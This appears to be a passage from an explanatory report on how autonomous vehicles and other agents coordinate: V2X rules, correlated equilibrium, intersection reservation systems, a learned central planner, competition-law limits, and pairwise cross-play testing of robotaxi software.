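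New equipment has been slow to arrive. In January, almost a year after the new rules took effect, Kapsch TrafficCom (2026) announced that its roadside unit was the first hardware certified under them. India exempted in-car C-V2X units from licensing on 10 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *India's V2X Framework*. India's band overlaps the American one by only 10 megahertz, so a car maker can't assume that one setting will work everywhere. These rules also don't specify which car goes first.

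Robotaxi companies don't appear to share their cars' plans with one another, but the evidence is thin. 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) states that the three cars in the Austin standoff had no way to communicate across brands. The article cites no company for this, and it says the Cybercab reversed to make room, whereas World Journal reported that the Zoox did. The claim is still plausible because neither J3216 nor the American radio rules require a robotaxi to announce its plans.

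### A signal that assigns roles

A traffic light coordinates drivers who know nothing about each other. The game theorist Robert Aumann described the general idea in 1974 and called it correlated equilibrium. A device picks a joint plan at random and sends each agent only its own part. The plan is stable if no agent can do better by ignoring its instruction while the others follow theirs.

In the narrow street, the device can send "go" to one car and "wait" to the other. A "go" signal means that the other car will wait, so going is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. Going after a "wait" signal would cause a crash. Every round is worth 1, compared with 1/12 for the best independent random policy. If the first car through gets 10 points and the second gets 9, as in the earlier example, giving each car an even chance of "go" earns each 9.5 points on average, whereas a fixed priority would always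 favour the same car.

The signal can come from accurate clocks in the two cars instead of a machine at the roadside, using a rule such as "northbound traffic has priority in the first half of every minute". But both cars must read the signal correctly. If each car independently misreads it 1% of the time, both go in about 1% of rounds, and the average result falls from 1 to 0.88. Designers can prevent some of these clashes by making a car wait when it is unsure what the signal was.

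### Reservations at an intersection

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone turned this idea into a booking system for driverless cars, which they described in full in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008).

1. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed and route to a computer at the intersection.
2. The computer divides the intersection into small tiles and simulates the car's path across them.
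3. If no other booking needs the same tile at the same time, it confirms the reservation. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and asks again.
4. A car enters only with a confirmed reservation.

In simulations where cars reserved passage through intersections, they lost far less time than at traffic lights. A lost message only causes a delay, since a car without a confirmation stops. Reservations also prevent crowding. For a side street with room for 60 cars, the system could accept 60 reservations and refuse the rest.

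The weakness of reservations is that every car stops if the computer granting them fails. Something similar happened in the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars waited for permission from a small group of remote assistants. Cars that get no answer could fall back on the rules for a four-way stop. But if only one car lost its connection, the others would still hold reservations, and it would have to give way to all of them.

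### A learned central planner

*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) replaces the booking rules with a neural network. A central program receives the position and speed of every car and broadcasts four numbers. Each car combines these with its own position and speed, then accelerates or slows down. Nobody defines what the numbers mean. The central program and the cars learn to use them by training in turns, each staying fixed while the other trains.

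The system had no collisions in 100 test runs, while two other learning methods had 31 and 35, but zero in 100 is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The researchers tested the system on the same 72 layouts they had used in training, which were 18 scenarios in four rotations each. The system controlled only three cars in each run, while two others drove at a constant speed. When it controlled five, 94% of runs succeeded.

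The main results also come from a single random seed, so another training run might do worse. The training schedule mattered too. The successful system trained with one controlled car before the researchers added two more. In a separate experiment that skipped this first phase, the same design succeeded only 80% of the time.

Lifshits and colleagues then tested a failure of the central signal by replacing its four numbers with zeros. The average score fell from 56.6 to -304.7, in a scoring system that deducts 300 points for a collision. The cars couldn't observe one another, so they had no other way to coordinate. Real cars would still have their own sensors and could at least brake.

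With random numbers as the signal, the score was still 25.7, much closer to the score with the trained signal than to the score with zeros. This suggests that the cars could often cope without meaningful instructions, although the paper concludes that the content of the signal is essential. The zeros may have hurt performance so much because they were unlike anything the cars had received in training.

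### Who may run the planner?

A company can set up a central planner for its own fleet, but rival companies would first have to agree on who runs it and decide what they are willing to reveal. A planner for an intersection would need each car's speed and its route over the next few seconds, which reveal almost nothing about a company's business. A planner for a supply chain would need forecasts, stock levels and perhaps the dates of planned promotions, which a retailer may not want its suppliers to see.

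Competition law also limits how rival firms can coordinate. A shared rule about who enters a junction first is unlikely to worry a regulator. But if two robotaxi companies used a common planner to keep their empty cars from crowding together, and it sent one company's cars to the north of the city and the other's to the south, that could amount to dividing the market, which competition law in most countries forbids. A common ordering agent for rival shops raises a similar problem if it lets one shop's plans influence another's orders or prices. Firms could reduce the risk by limiting the planner to physical capacity, such as delivery slots at a depot, and keeping prices and customers out of it.

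### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of failure | Suitable remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several equally good plans | A published rule | Situations that nobody foresaw |
| Identical agents that need different roles | A visible difference, random timing or opinion-guided choice | Near-ties and failed aborts |
| Private habits from training | A published rule or Other-Play | Habits that nobody noticed |
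| Crowding | Quotas by fleet number, or reservations | Failure of the planner; rival fleets |
| Small changes that grow along a chain | Weaker reactions, longer gaps or spending limits | Slow response to real changes |
| Messages that leave work unassigned | A named agent for each task, and checks on the result | Extra time |

Assigning roles does not reduce the bullwhip effect. The retailer in the Beer Game already has an assigned role, and the effect comes from how strongly each stage reacts to the one before it. The spending limits and joint training that Long and colleagues tested address those reactions directly. Conversely, a smoother ordering rule would not help two cars decide which should reverse.

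Some failures need two remedies. For example, a timetable stops shops that share a depot from all ordering on Monday, but each shop can still order far too much on its assigned day.

### Testing every pair

A company that tests its agent alone can miss every failure that depends on the agent's partner. It can find these failures by testing the agents in pairs and recording a joint score in every cell of a table with one row and one column for each agent.

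Suppose a city asks four robotaxi companies to test their software on a simulated narrow street. Each program first drives the empty street 100 times, then meets each program, including a copy of itself, 100 times. The invented figures below show how many runs succeeded.

| Program | Alone | With A | With B | With C | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 2 |
| B | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 99 |
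| C | 100 | 97 | 97 | 4 | 98 |
| D | 99 | 2 | 99 | 98 | 99 |

All four programs pass when tested alone, but two of the ten pairings fail. Program A gives way to uphill traffic and program D gives way to downhill traffic, so when they meet, either both wait or both go. Program C waits 2 seconds for the other car to move and then sets off. This works with A, B and D, but two copies of C start together, brake, and start together again.

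Both failures count as miscoordination under the substitution test because every program does well with other partners. If C had scored badly with every partner, an individual fault would be more likely. Testing with one standard partner isn't enough, because a city that tested every program only against B would approve all four.

The average over the ten pairings is 79%, which isn't typical of either the pairs that work or the pairs that fail. A better summary would give the worst score and how often each pair is likely to meet. If C's owner had 90% of the city's robotaxis, 81% of random meetings between robotaxis would involve two copies of C.

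Qi and colleagues published a real table of this kind for their narrow passage. "Plan A" and "plan B" cars always play their part in one of the two solutions, whatever the other car does. The "closer first" car uses the position rule described above. Each cell gives the success rate over 100 runs.

| Car 1 | Car 2: plan A | Car 2: plan B | Car 2: closer first | Car 2: opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
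| Plan A | 100% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| Plan B | 0% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Closer first | 48% | 51% | 76% | 100% |
| Opinion-guided | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the researchers had tested each strategy only with its own copy, plan A and plan B would have looked as good as the opinion-guided method. They also designed both the method and its opponents, and every opponent would carry out one of the two plans. Including other companies' software would make the test harder.

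A pair of cars can complete 100 test runs without a failure and still have a failure rate of 3%. In a city where such pairs meet 1,000 times a day, that rate would mean 30 blocked streets a day. To show with 95% confidence that a pair fails less than once in 10,000 meetings, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. They could find many faults sooner by concentrating on cars that arrive at nearly the same time, as Cheng and colleagues did.

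The number of tests also grows quickly as programs are added. Twenty programs make 210 pairings and 1,540 groups of three, including those in which a program meets copies of itself. Companies may also refuse to give rivals their software, although a neutral laboratory could run sealed copies and publish only the scores. When one company updates its program, the laboratory has to repeat only the pairings that include it, which are four of the ten in the invented example.
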